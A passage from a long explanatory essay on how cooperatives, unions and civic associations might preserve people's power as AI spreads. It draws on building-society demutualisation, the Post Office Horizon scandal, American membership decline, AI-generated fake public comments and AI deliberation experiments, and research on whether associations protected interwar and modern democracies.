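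Borrowers often ended up worse off after conversion. Cook and colleagues cite a calculation that, after about four years, higher interest would typically have cost a mortgage payer more than the windfall was worth. The Building Societies Association, which represents the remaining societies, helped pay for their study, but independent surveys from 1998 also found that nine of the ten cheapest large mortgage lenders were building societies. At Bradford & Bingley, 60% of the borrowers who voted wanted to remain members of a building society. The savers outvoted them, and the board, which had opposed conversion, accepted the result. The average payout was forecast at £2,000 but was actually about £610.

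The BSA keeps a list of what became of the societies that left.

| Society | Left the sector | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Abbey National | 1989 | Santander bought it in 2004 |
| Cheltenham & Gloucester | 1995 | Lloyds bought it, and moved its branches to TSB in 2013 |
| National & Provincial | 1996 | Abbey National bought it |
| Alliance & Leicester | 1997 | Santander bought it in 2008 |
| Halifax | 1997 | It merged with Bank of Scotland in 2001, and Lloyds took over the group in 2009 |
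| Woolwich | 1997 | Barclays bought it in 2000 |
| Bristol & West | 1997 | Bank of Ireland bought it |
| Northern Rock | 1997 | The government nationalised it in 2008 |
| Birmingham Midshires | 1999 | Halifax bought it |
| Bradford & Bingley | 2000 | The government nationalised its mortgages in 2008, and Santander took its savings accounts |

None of the building societies that became banks is independent today. Northern Rock's collapse was closely connected to its conversion. A building society must get at least half of its funds from its members, but by 2007 Northern Rock got less than a quarter from ordinary savers and borrowed most of the rest on financial markets, which then stopped lending. The Dunfermline Building Society stayed mutual but still failed in 2009 after risky commercial lending.

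Part of Northern Rock eventually returned to member ownership. Virgin Money bought its healthy business in 2012, and Nationwide, the largest remaining building society, bought Virgin Money in 2024. Nationwide's *A message from our Chairman* (2024) stressed that members still owned the society. But they never got a vote on the purchase, so they had lost much of their say in its decisions.

An AI company that wanted to buy out a cooperative could make a similar offer, and members who had lost their wages would find it harder to refuse than British savers did. The building societies that survived protected themselves by making new members sign over any future windfall to charity. Italian cooperatives must put at least 30% of their profits into reserves that members can never share out. These protections work best if members adopt them before anyone makes an offer, but a parliament can still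 remove them, as Britain's did in 1986.

### Who could own the AI

A few cooperatives already own AI or the data it needs. READ-COOP, a cooperative based in Innsbruck, Austria, runs Transkribus, an AI service that reads old handwriting. Its members include archives, universities and libraries, which provide many of the transcribed pages used to train its models. The users own the model as well as the business, which works partly because the task is narrow and they have documents that nobody else has.

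Data cooperatives try to do the same for personal information. MIDATA, which began in Switzerland in 2015, lets people store their health data and decide which research projects may use them. Pooling gives members more leverage, since a developer can easily do without one person's records but not without everybody's. Pooling doesn't help with text and pictures that developers have already copied from the internet. A data cooperative has the most leverage if its members keep producing new data that are hard to get elsewhere, such as medical records or farm measurements.

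Larger cooperatives tend to rent AI from technology companies. Land O'Lakes, an American farm cooperative, worked with Microsoft on an AI assistant for crop advisers. The farmers who vote in the cooperative have no vote in Microsoft.

People can also share computing power without sharing ownership. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained a model called INTELLECT-2 on computers contributed by volunteers and firms around the world, starting from a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had released. Contributing did not make them members of any organisation. Switzerland's public universities released their own model, Apertus, in the same year. Anyone may use it, but they trained it on a state-funded supercomputer, so it belongs to the public sector. An essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review calls for long-term investment in cooperatives so that people can treat AI as a communal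 resource. Most of the organisations it recommends teach, advise or campaign, which may be useful but does not change who owns AI.

These projects are tiny compared with the leading AI companies. Mondragon's central fund collected about €581 million in roughly its first 25 years. The biggest technology companies together plan to spend that much about every seven hours this year. The 300 largest cooperatives have combined revenue of more than $2 trillion a year, but many are insurers, banks and farm suppliers that owe most of the money to policyholders, depositors or farmers and could not responsibly bet it on a race to build the best model.

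Cooperatives may not have to train their own AI models. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with suitable computers can then run the model. The best of these open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, which is close enough for many businesses. A server with eight advanced AI chips could run a good model, though not train a leading one, and costs very roughly $400,000. A cooperative with 1,000 members could buy one for about $400 each, plus the cost of electricity and someone to maintain it.

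A cooperative that did this would still depend on the developer for the next version. If the developer stopped publishing its weights, the members could keep the old model, but it would gradually fall behind newer ones. Competitors could also use the open weights at the same low cost, and they would push prices down until little was left for dividends, as in the example of the automated rival. Open weights would therefore probably do more for members' control than for their income. A union or credit union that runs its own model can keep its records private, and no supplier can change the model or cut it off during a dispute.

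## How associations help people notice and respond to a loss of control

A vote in a union or cooperative is of little use to members who don't notice that they are losing control or can't agree on what to do. Civic capacity is a society's ability to notice a shared problem, agree on a response and carry it out. *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Douglas and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) divides the ability to respond to a threat into three parts: reasoning capacity to recognise the problem and work out what would help, coordination capacity to act together, and implementation capacity to carry out the response.

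### Noticing, coordinating and acting

A scandal at the British Post Office shows how an association can help at each step. From 1999, sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, had to use an accounting system named Horizon. It often reported that money was missing when it wasn't. The Post Office made sub-postmasters repay the supposed shortfalls, and courts convicted more than 900 people on evidence from the system. English courts presumed a computer was working properly unless somebody gave them reason to doubt it.

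Each sub-postmaster could see only their own accounts, and helpline staff told many callers that nobody else had the problem. In 2009, after the magazine Computer Weekly published seven of their stories, former sub-postmaster Alan Bates and others met in a village hall and founded the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance. Once they compared notes, a software fault looked far more likely than theft by so many people who had never met.

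The alliance also made it possible for sub-postmasters to sue the Post Office. None of them could afford to do so alone, but 555 sued together, with money from a firm that funds lawsuits. In 2019 a judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in 2024, after a television drama made the case famous. Journalists, lawyers and a few politicians did much of the work, and the judgment still came ten years after the meeting in the village hall.

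Sub-postmasters already had a national federation, but it had defended Horizon for years. By 2015 the Post Office was funding it, and the judge concluded that it was not independent. The federation had clearly been captured, and this left members worse off than they would have been without one, because outsiders assumed that somebody was speaking for them.

Members of a union or claimants' group could compare notes in the same way about an AI system that refuses benefits or dismisses staff. But Horizon's victims knew something was wrong because they were losing money. Somebody whose news, entertainment and advice slowly drift towards what suits an AI company may not notice any harm to compare with other people's.

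### How a loss of capacity feeds on itself

Some threats weaken people's ability to fight them. Douglas and Cotton-Barratt call this a disempowerment spiral. In their example, a criminal gang intimidates witnesses and corrupts the police, which makes its next crimes easier. At some point the city can no longer recover without outside help. *Disempowerment spirals* stresses that this critical threshold usually comes well before people have lost all their power.

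Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a town starts with a civic capacity of 100, and each unit of a problem, P, takes away one unit of capacity. The problem grows by 25% a year, while the town removes an amount equal to 10% of its remaining capacity:

Yearly change in P = 0.25P − 0.10 × (100 − P) = 0.35P − 10

The problem shrinks if P is below about 28.6 and grows if P is higher. A town where P is 25 solves the problem within seven years. A town where P is 35 still has 65% of its capacity, but loses nearly all of it in eight years.

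Now suppose an association helps the second town remove 15% instead of 10%. The threshold rises to 37.5, so the town recovers. If people start the association two years later, P will already have passed 40, and the same help will no longer be enough.

Douglas and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that they have no tight argument that most existential risks work like this, and their evidence is mainly analogies. Nobody can measure how close a real society is to such a threshold. But if the reasoning is right, people have a reason to protect their associations before they need them.

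### How American federations lost their members

Unlike British building societies, whose members voted to sell, America's largest associations lost their members without any such vote. The Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol describes this loss in *Diminished Democracy* (2003) and several articles.

In 1955, more than two dozen American federations each had between 1% and 12% of adults as members, according to Skocpol's *Voice and Inequality*. The federations included veterans' groups, women's clubs, parent-teacher associations and lodges. Most had local branches that elected officers and sent delegates to state and national meetings. Skocpol estimated in *The American Prospect* (2004) that 3% to 5% of adults held some leadership role in the 20 largest federations. People with ordinary jobs learned to run meetings, keep accounts and argue in public.

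The federations also got results, such as the GI Bill of 1944, which paid for millions of veterans to study. The American Legion, a veterans' organisation, drafted the bill, and its branches across the country lobbied both conservative and liberal members of Congress to pass it.

Between 1960 and 1990 the number of national associations rose from about 6,000 to 23,000, while the old federations shrank. Many new groups had no members, and others had supporters who sent money by post. Even those with local branches had far fewer than the old federations, according to Skocpol's figures in The American Prospect. The last column gives the average number of members per local group.

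| Organisation | Year | Members | Local groups | Members per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Federation of Women's Clubs | 1955 | 826,000 | 15,168 | about 54 |
| Sierra Club | 1990 | 565,000 | 378 | about 1,500 |
| National Organization for Women | 1993 | 280,000 | 800 | 350 |

A group of 1,500 people is too large to meet in a hall and know one another by name, as a group of 54 can. The largest new organization, the American Association of Retired Persons, had more than 33 million members, but only 5–10% of them belonged to a local chapter.

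Skocpol gives several causes. Most of the old federations excluded Black people and separated men from women, practices that younger Americans increasingly rejected. The Vietnam War divided the generations and classes that earlier wars had brought together in veterans' groups. Many of the educated women who had run local clubs took paid jobs. Professionals left early. At least four-fifths of Massachusetts state senators listed memberships in such federations until 1960, but after 1965 they listed advocacy groups and non-profit boards instead.

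Leaders also found that they could manage without members. A founder who wanted national influence in 1900 had to travel from town to town setting up branches, because dues and volunteers were the only dependable resources. By 1970 such a founder could get a foundation grant, hire lawyers and buy a mailing list. Supporters recruited by mail were easier to deal with because they didn't choose the leaders or debate policy. Associations therefore lost much of their need for people's participation decades before AI could threaten to reduce employers' and governments' need for it.

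### Putnam and the critics

Robert Putnam, another Harvard political scientist, put more weight on individual habits. His 2000 book *Bowling Alone* reported that Americans attended an average of 12 club meetings a year in the mid-1970s but only five by 1999. He attributed perhaps half of the general decline in civic life to younger generations replacing more active older ones, and blamed television for much of the rest.

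Skocpol objected in The American Prospect (2001) that the surveys could miss newer ways of getting together, such as parents meeting at their children's sports matches, but accepted that younger adults had stopped joining the old federations from about the mid-1960s. Parents who meet at matches may become friends and even organise a petition, but they have no treasurer and no branch in the next town.

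Skocpol's account has critics too. In *Replacing Members with Managers?*, Walker, McCarthy and Baumgartner (2011) counted American advocacy groups between 1965 and 1997 and found that the share without members had not grown. Groups without members had not displaced membership groups in the three fields they studied most closely: peace, women's issues and human rights. Membership groups seemed to provide a base from which professional ones could start.

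This weakens the claim that professional groups pushed membership groups out. It is weaker evidence about what members lost, because the study counted organisations rather than the people in them, and it covered advocacy groups but not the lodges and women's clubs where the losses were greatest. Walker and colleagues note that members of modern groups may increasingly resemble mere supporters.

### European parties without members

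European political parties went through a similar change. Van Biezen, Mair and Poguntke, in *Going, going, . . . gone?*, compared party membership around 1980 and in the late 2000s. In 13 long-established democracies, membership had nearly halved. Britain's parties had lost 68% of their members and Norway's 63%. Across 27 European democracies, members made up an average of 4.7% of the electorate, and in Britain only 1.2%. Greece and Spain were exceptions to the decline, but both had started from very low numbers after their dictatorships ended in the 1970s.

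Many of the remaining party members did little, and in Denmark six out of seven were inactive. Van Biezen and colleagues suggested that members had come to belong more to the outer ring of the political class than to civil society.

Peter Mair argued in his 2006 essay *Ruling the Void*, later a book, that voters and politicians were withdrawing from each other. Citizens stopped voting and joining parties, while politicians moved closer to the state, which increasingly supplied their money and careers. The most extreme case is Geert Wilders's Freedom Party in the Netherlands, which won more seats than any other party in 2023 even though Wilders is its only member.

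A decline in membership numbers can reverse quickly. Britain's Labour Party had fewer than 200,000 members in 2014 and more than 550,000 three years later, after it let members and registered supporters choose its leader on equal terms. Many of the new members left within a few years. A contested decision evidently draws people in, but keeping them takes something more, such as friends or regular work to do.

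### Who takes part now

Shearer, Wang and colleagues surveyed 5,393 American adults in the second half of 2025 and sorted them by how they took part in public life (*How Americans Are Engaged With News, Politics, Religion and Civic Life*, 2026).

| Group | Share of adults | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilizers | 9% | Take part in nearly everything, including political campaigns |
| Connectors | 28% | Join groups, give to charity and attend religious services, but do little political work |
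| Spectators | 31% | Follow the news but seldom join or volunteer |
| Outsiders | 31% | Do little of any of this |

About three in ten adults had belonged to a group in the past year. The people in the first two rows of the table make up 37% of adults but roughly four-fifths of these members. In Douglas and Cotton-Barratt's terms, Spectators have some of the information they need to notice a problem but few ties that would help them act on it. Adults under 30 were more than twice as likely as those over 65 to be Spectators, although they were also somewhat more likely to volunteer.

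Outsiders tend to have less education and lower incomes. The people who would struggle most if they lost their wages are therefore less likely to belong to a group that could help. The survey took place only once, so it can't show whether participation is falling.

Volunteering has a longer record. AmeriCorps, the US agency for national service, reported that the share of Americans who volunteered through an organisation fell by seven percentage points during the pandemic, then recovered by 5.1 to reach 28% in 2023 (Gamboa, 2026, *Points of Light to unveil new strategy*). The Census Bureau released the 2025 round of the survey on 1 December 2026, so researchers can now check whether the recovery lasted (Newsroom America, 2026, *Census Bureau and AmeriCorps Release 2025 Civic Engagement and Volunteering Survey*). But volunteering differs from membership, because someone can pack boxes at a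 food bank for an afternoon without having any say in how the food bank works.

### What a town loses with its newspaper

The effects of a lodge closing are hard to measure because lodges usually fade away over decades. Researchers have been able to study the effects of newspaper closures because a newspaper closes on a particular day. Most newspapers are businesses and don't count as community networks, but towns rely on them to notice much of what goes wrong locally.

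In *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (2020), Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy compared what US local governments paid to borrow before and after a newspaper closed with what similar places paid where the newspapers survived. Borrowing costs rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points after a closure, or about $650,000 on a typical bond issue. Government wages and deficits rose too, which fits the idea that officials became less careful once reporters stopped watching.

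A town's decline might cause it to lose both its newspaper and its creditworthiness. To try to rule this out, the study compared neighbouring counties and used the spread of Craigslist, a website that took advertising from newspapers for reasons unrelated to local budgets. The results held up, so the closures probably caused much of the increase.

Sam Schulhofer-Wohl and Miguel Garrido studied elections after the Cincinnati Post closed at the end of 2007, on a date that a business agreement had fixed 30 years earlier. The next year, fewer candidates ran for local office in the Kentucky suburbs that had relied on the paper most, incumbents won more often and turnout fell. Turnout was still lower in 2010. These estimates are imprecise because they come from one newspaper and a few small towns. Using data from 1869 to 2004, Matthew Gentzkow, Jesse Shapiro and Michael Sinkinson found that a county's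 first newspaper raised turnout in presidential elections by about one percentage point.

These effects are modest. A town can lose its newspaper and still borrow money and hold elections. The damage would be worse if its unions and churches had closed too, because those groups could no longer pass on the kind of news the paper used to report.

### Whether capacity was already weak before AI

The 2026 forum post that questioned whether institutions serve people fairly well today also argues that people have already become collectively worse at recognising problems and that governments have stopped correcting them. If so, AI would spread faster and meet less resistance than Kulveit and colleagues predict. In the example town with invented numbers, P would start at 35 instead of 25.

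The post draws its evidence from American schools, media and government, and its best evidence of decline is the figures on reading. In an international survey, the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. People who struggle with long texts will find it hard to challenge a planning application or a benefits decision. But literacy is only one part of civic capacity. Members of Victorian friendly societies had much less schooling than Americans do now, but they ran thousands of lodges.

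The argument about the media is weaker. In 1987 regulators abolished the Fairness Doctrine, which had required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Partisan radio and television grew afterward, but the doctrine had never applied to newspapers or cable channels, and other changes, such as the spread of cable, happened around the same time.

For government, the post relies on a 2014 study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, which examined 1,779 policy questions between 1981 and 2002. It found that average citizens had almost no independent influence after accounting for the views of richer people and interest groups. Other political scientists replied that middle-income and rich Americans usually agreed. In the 185 cases where majorities of the two groups disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time, a small advantage. The study also can't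 show a decline in citizens' influence, because it treats two decades as a single period.

Skocpol's membership figures and the data on European parties would support the post's conclusion better than most of the evidence it uses, because they record how people in many democracies lost, over time, organisations through which they could act together. But this doesn't show that people have lost the ability to respond. The sub-postmasters founded their alliance in 2009, when British party membership was near its lowest, and residents have formed hundreds of groups against data centres in the past two years.

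### How AI could crowd people out

AI may make it easy to fake public participation. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, a set of rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the roughly 22 million comments were fake. One 19-year-old student had submitted 7.7 million of them.

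Most of those comments used obvious templates, but AI can write each one differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to submit 1,001 comments on a health programme in Idaho, more than half of all the comments the government received. He then withdrew them. In a test, people did no better than chance at telling his comments from real ones.

More recently, the Los Angeles Times reported that opponents of rules to phase out gas heaters in Southern California had used an AI-powered campaign service to send the regional air regulator more than 20,000 comments. Some people listed as senders said they had not written anything. The regulator's board rejected the rules in 2025 by seven votes to five. The comments may not have changed any votes, since business groups and several cities also opposed the rules.

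Fake comments could make genuine associations more valuable. A regulator that can't check whether 20,000 commenters are real can still check that a tenants' union has 3,000 dues-paying members who elected the person speaking for them at the hearing. But officials may give up on open consultation and listen only to organisations they already know, which would shut out newer groups.

In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), the political scientist David Altman warns that AI can draft a law, find people likely to sign a petition for it and write a different message for each voter. Campaigns that once took activists years could take days. Altman imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI-run campaign wins a referendum on mass deportation with 58% of the vote. Altman's proposed remedies include labels on AI-generated content, AI platforms run in the public interest and independent audits.

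As democracy.community points out, the scenario is fiction, and the real cases are less convincing. Altman says a fake recording may have swayed Slovakia's close election in 2023, but the winning party won by about five points. Altman also cites the 2016 Brexit referendum, which predates generative AI. Better evidence that AI can persuade comes from a 2025 study in *Science*, in which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested conversations with 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models changed people's political views, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

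Altman's most important point for associations applies even when no one is deceived. A petition campaign used to need hundreds of volunteers, so its leaders had to recruit them, listen to them and keep them happy. Some of those volunteers stayed together afterwards. If software can collect the signatures, leaders can win without building anything that lasts, much as direct mail let them raise money without holding meetings.

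In existing associations, AI can take minutes, translate leaflets, chase late dues and summarize a 300-page planning application in two pages. This would help a small group whose only active member is exhausted. But people also learned to run associations by doing these chores. Skocpol estimates that a local branch needed at least a dozen officers and committee leaders a year. At that rate, the women's federation needed about 182,000, or more than a fifth of its members. An association that automates this work has fewer reasons to ask a shy newcomer to help, and fewer people who could take over if the software failed or its owner withdrew it.

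People also joined associations for company, and some became politically active later. AI can now supply some of that company. In 2025 Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, found that 72% of US teenagers had tried an AI companion. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in experiments that talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person.

Heavy use looks less healthy. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 adults to different versions of ChatGPT and kinds of conversation for four weeks. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Neither study tested whether people with AI companions leave their clubs or churches, which would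 take years to find out.

### Using AI to deliberate

Large groups find discussion hard because only one person can speak at a time and somebody has to summarise what everyone thinks. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator in a study of more than 5,700 people in Britain, published in Science in 2024. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on questions such as immigration. The AI drafted several joint statements, predicted how each person would rank them, and showed the group the one it expected to win most support. Members criticised this statement, and the AI revised it.

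Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The human mediators were other participants with no professional training, so the comparison was easy for the AI. The groups also had nothing at stake, whereas employers and unions disagree mainly because they want different things, which a well-written statement won't change.

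In another experiment, Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023) paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun control to discuss it in an online chat. In some pairs, an AI suggested more polite ways for one person to phrase their messages before sending them. Their partners rated the conversations as better and became more willing to respect the other side's right to its view. Participants' opinions on gun control didn't change noticeably. Such suggestions could help an association whose members are falling out, a common reason associations end.

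Lazar and Manuali argue in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2024) that language models should stay out of formal democratic decisions but could help people find information, form groups and hold leaders to account. Associations would then be the main users of these models. Weinberg warns in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (2026) that democratic institutions can't yet govern AI-assisted deliberation properly. A union that lets a model summarise its members' views has the same problem on a smaller scale, because whoever controls the model can influence what the members appear to want.

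Taiwan has tried this on real policies. In 2014, volunteers from g0v, a community of programmers and activists, began a consultation process called vTaiwan at a minister's invitation. vTaiwan used Polis, software that lets people agree or disagree with short statements but not reply to them. Polis then uses statistics to find statements that opposing camps both support.

In 2015 vTaiwan took up the dispute between Uber and taxi drivers. People on both sides agreed that drivers should have proper insurance and licences. The government discussed the results with Uber and taxi associations in a public meeting, and in 2016 it changed the rules so that licensed taxis could work through apps. Uber resisted, and it left the country for two months in 2017 after fines rose. It came back working with licensed car-rental companies.

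A consultation on online alcohol sales had less effect. Participants agreed on safeguards against sales to children, and the government put them into a draft law, but the ban on online sales stayed. By 2018 vTaiwan had dealt with 26 issues, and about 80% had reportedly led to some government action, though "action" could mean much less than a new law.

In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen people and selected about 450 to discuss online fraud in small groups. AI helped run and summarise the discussions. The participants wanted platforms to verify who paid for advertisements, and that July parliament passed a law requiring it. Taiwanese people were already furious about fake investment advertisements that used celebrities' faces, so parliament might have acted anyway.

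AI companies have proposed their own consultations. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* objects that these would be non-binding and would avoid the questions that matter most to the companies' profits, such as who decides when to release a new model and who gets the money. Taiwan's government had no duty to follow vTaiwan's results either, and it brought vTaiwan few new issues after 2018. The Uber consultation produced firm rules, probably in part because taxi drivers had associations that could fill the streets of Taipei with their cars. People who wanted to buy wine online had nothing similar.

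## When strong civil society protects democracy and when it does not

Sub-postmasters and taxi drivers used their associations to change particular decisions. Political scientists have found that countries with more active associations are generally better at keeping democracy itself, but there are serious exceptions. Clubs helped the Nazi Party recruit members in the 1920s, and in rural Sierra Leone, people take part in community life most where local chiefs face the least competition for power.

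### How associations may deter a takeover

In a 2015 working paper, *Institutional Subsystems and the Survival of Democracy*, Michael Bernhard, Allen Hicken, Christopher Reenock and Staffan Lindberg argued that active associations and well-organised parties can deter people from trying to end a democracy because they pose a credible threat of resistance. For example, officers are less likely to attempt a coup if they expect unions to strike against it.

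They then tested this on every democracy that existed between 1900 and 2010. They counted a country as democratic if it held competitive elections and at least half of its men could vote, which gave them 204 periods of democracy, 83 of which ended in breakdown. Their measure of civil society came from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that asks several experts to rate each country. A country gets a low rating if the state controls its organisations, and a high one if it has many kinds of organisation and people are active in them.

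A civil society rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a 68% lower risk of democratic breakdown in any given year, or 63% after adjusting for errors in the experts' ratings. An income of $4,000 per person rather than $2,000 was associated with a 49% lower risk. The reduction in risk associated with well-organised parties shrank from 45% to 14% after the same kind of adjustment.

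About 2% of the democracies in the data broke down in an average year. At that rate, a democracy has a 67% chance of lasting 20 years. If its yearly risk is 63% lower, the chance rises to 86%.

Governments often crush associations on the way to ending democracy, so cause and effect could run the other way. But the ratings varied more than twice as much between democracies as within them, so the result comes mainly from comparing countries whose associations had been strong or weak for years, rather than from associations that collapsed along with democracy. Bernhard and colleagues also accounted for income, economic growth, past military rule and several other differences between countries.

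Comparing countries in this way can mislead. Countries with active associations may also have old habits of compromise that nobody measured, and those habits might be protecting democracy instead. Experts may also remember associations more favourably in countries where democracy survived. And the comparison shows little about what happens when membership falls within one country, as it has in the United States and much of Europe.

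Associations also did not reliably protect against breakdowns caused by civil war. This makes sense if associations work by deterrence, because people who are already fighting are hard to deter, and each side may have its own associations.

In *A Boon or a Bane?*, Tusalem (2007) found a similar pattern among 65 countries that had moved towards democracy since the 1970s. Those with a stronger civil society before and after the change had more political freedom and stability, and were less likely to have military coups. But Tusalem measured civil society after the change by the density of non-governmental organisations and their membership, and these organisations can include professional charities as well as groups run by their members.

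### Democracies that stopped a decline

Many democracies weaken for years before they break down. Between 1900 and 2019, 64 democratic countries went through 96 such declines, and only 19 ended without a breakdown. Declines have become more common since the Cold War, yet *Civil Society and Political Parties Revisited* (Lührmann, 2015) reports that V-Dem's ratings of civil society rose sharply after the Cold War ended. One explanation is that the world gained many new democracies, which tend to be fragile. The ratings may also partly reflect organisations with foreign grants and few members.

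More recent research appears more hopeful. Marina Nord and colleagues reported in 2025 that 52% of declines in democracy since 1900 had been reversed, and 73% of those in the past 30 years. Their figures are higher partly because they include countries that lost democracy and soon regained it. Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr replied the same year that most recent recoveries had not lasted.

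In Slovakia, associations helped stop a decline in democracy. In the 1990s the prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar, used state television for propaganda and the security services to harass opponents. Slovak civil society was fairly weak, but before the 1998 election existing groups formed three coalitions. One encouraged young people to vote, another documented bias on state television, and a third sent volunteers to watch the polling stations. The opposition parties had also agreed to work together. They won almost 60% of the vote and formed a government without Mečiar. The volunteers made the election harder to steal, but replacing Mečiar also required opposition parties that people could vote for.

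On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. People had only hours to respond. Citizens and parliamentary staff obstructed the soldiers, many of whom were reluctant to use force, while 190 members got inside and voted to end martial law. One of the country's two main union federations called a strike to demand Yoon's resignation. Parliament impeached him 11 days later, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. Protesters gave parliament and the court time to use their legal power to stop Yoon.

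V-Dem's 2023 report found that eight countries whose democracies had recovered had similar features, such as mass protest and an opposition that worked with civil society. But researchers who look only at recoveries can't tell how often the same efforts fail.

### How German clubs helped the Nazis

Berman (1997), in *Civil Society and the Collapse of the Weimar Republic*, argued that Germany's many clubs helped the Nazis gain support. After the Second World War, many scholars had thought that the Nazis appealed mainly to isolated people in a society with few associations. But Germans had joined clubs in enormous numbers, partly out of frustration with their parties and government. Socialists, Catholics and middle-class Protestants each had their own choirs and bird-watching clubs, so club life did little to bring them together. The Nazis recruited experienced organisers from the middle-class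 clubs and used their contacts to reach other members.

They also took over whole organisations. The Reichslandbund, a farmers' league, had 5.6 million members by the end of the 1920s, many of whom were losing patience with its leaders. From 1930 the Nazi official Walther Darré placed supporters in its lower ranks and then in senior posts. One supporter became one of the league's four presidents. In 1932 the league, which farmers had joined to protect their own interests, endorsed the Nazis and campaigned for Hitler.

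In *Bowling for Fascism*, Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017) tested the general argument in 229 German towns and cities. They counted 22,127 associations in local directories from the 1920s, leaving out political and religious groups. Nearly half were sports clubs, choirs, gymnastics clubs or groups of animal breeders. The researchers compared the number of associations per 1,000 residents with a sample of Nazi Party membership cards from 1925 to January 1933.

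In towns with more associations than the median, about 35 people per 1,000 joined the party, compared with 28 in the other towns. People joined at least 15% faster in towns where association density was one standard deviation higher, after adjusting for population and the shares of Catholics and blue-collar workers. The pattern held even for clubs with no military or nationalist purpose, such as chess and hiking clubs.

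Towns with more clubs might have differed in some other way that favoured the Nazis. To address this, Satyanath and colleagues used records of gymnasts and singers from the early 1860s, when such clubs were mostly liberal. Towns where these clubs were more active then still had more associations in the 1920s, and the earlier club activity also predicted Nazi recruitment.

Emil Wissner, a salesman in Marburg, had belonged to a gymnastics club since 1904. He joined the Nazi Party in 1929 and won over many people he knew through his clubs. Personal contact mattered most while the party was small. In the March 1933 election, towns with an association density one standard deviation higher gave the party only about 1.4 percentage points more of the vote, compared with its average of 40% in the towns studied. The clubs therefore helped the Nazis build their organisation, but they explain little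 of the final vote.

The effect also depended on each German state's government. Satyanath and colleagues rated the states' stability by how long the same government and the same party had stayed in power, and by the share of time that at least one of the main pro-democratic parties had governed. They analysed Prussia separately because it contained about half of the towns. The last column of the table shows how many standard deviations Nazi recruitment rises when association density rises by one standard deviation.

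| Where the towns were | Number of towns | Increase in recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Less stable states | 58 | 0.44 |
| Prussia | 119 | 0.14 (could be chance) |
| More stable states outside Prussia | 48 | −0.02 (could be chance) |

Prussia had the same coalition for most of the period from 1919 to 1932, and clubs there appear to have helped the Nazis little or not at all, although they helped the party elsewhere in Germany. The Prussian government regularly banned Nazi and Communist rallies and stopped Hitler from speaking for long periods. Its police may have prevented the Nazis from making full use of the clubs, or stable government may have given members less reason to want a radical party. The data can't separate these explanations.

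### Democracies that survived the same years

Researchers who compare countries take a more favourable view of interwar associations. *The Real Lessons of the Interwar Years* (Cornell, Møller and Skaaning, 2017) examines 44 periods of democracy between 1918 and 1939, 27 of which ended in breakdown. It finds that civil society generally made democracy more stable, but accepts that dense networks may have helped democracy's enemies in Germany, Austria and northern Italy.

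Finland and Czechoslovakia are their main examples. Both were new democracies with a dictatorship next door, and Finland had just been through a civil war. Most countries in a similar position became dictatorships, but these two had stronger associations and kept their democracies until at least 1938. Czechoslovakia also had Germany's problem on a smaller scale. Konrad Henlein, who led its German gymnastics association, later founded the party that helped Hitler break up the country.

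Other democracies survived because their parties and associations united against extremists. In a Brussels by-election in 1937, the Catholic Church and all the other parties, including the Communists, backed Paul van Zeeland against Léon Degrelle, the leader of Belgium's fascist-inspired Rexist movement. Degrelle lost heavily, and his movement declined. On the day Hitler became chancellor, three of Denmark's four largest parties agreed on a plan to deal with the Depression. The Danish Nazis won only about 2% of the vote in 1939.

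Countries with strong associations tended to have other advantages, such as long experience of democracy, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to the associations. Among European countries and former British settler colonies, every one that had been a democracy for at least ten years before the First World War was still one in 1939. But *Democratic Legacies, the Associational Landscape, and Democratic Survival* reports that democracies with stronger associations were still more likely to survive after accounting for many structural and institutional differences.

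Long experience of elections did not always protect democracy. Uruguay had held competitive elections before the war, but its president seized power in 1933. *Democratic Stability in an Age of Crisis* (Cornell, Møller and Skaaning) attributes this partly to a civil society that was underdeveloped compared with the country's parties. Democracy returned quickly after the economic crisis passed.

The German findings and the international ones can both be correct. A country with many associations may be better protected on average, even if a party that is already growing recruits fastest in the towns where people know one another. Comparing German towns doesn't show whether Germany as a whole would have been safer with fewer clubs. Berman thinks it would have been, but there is no way to test this.

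### How chiefs in Sierra Leone capture community life

An association can also lose its independence to someone already in power. In *Chiefs*, Acemoglu, Reed and Robinson (2013) studied this in rural Sierra Leone, where paramount chiefs settle disputes, raise taxes and control the use of land. British officials set up the system in 1896 and decided which families could provide a chief. A council of local notables still elects each chief for life from these ruling families. Some of the 149 chiefdoms have one or two ruling families, while others have eight or more. A chief has less reason to fear losing power to a rival when there are few ruling families.

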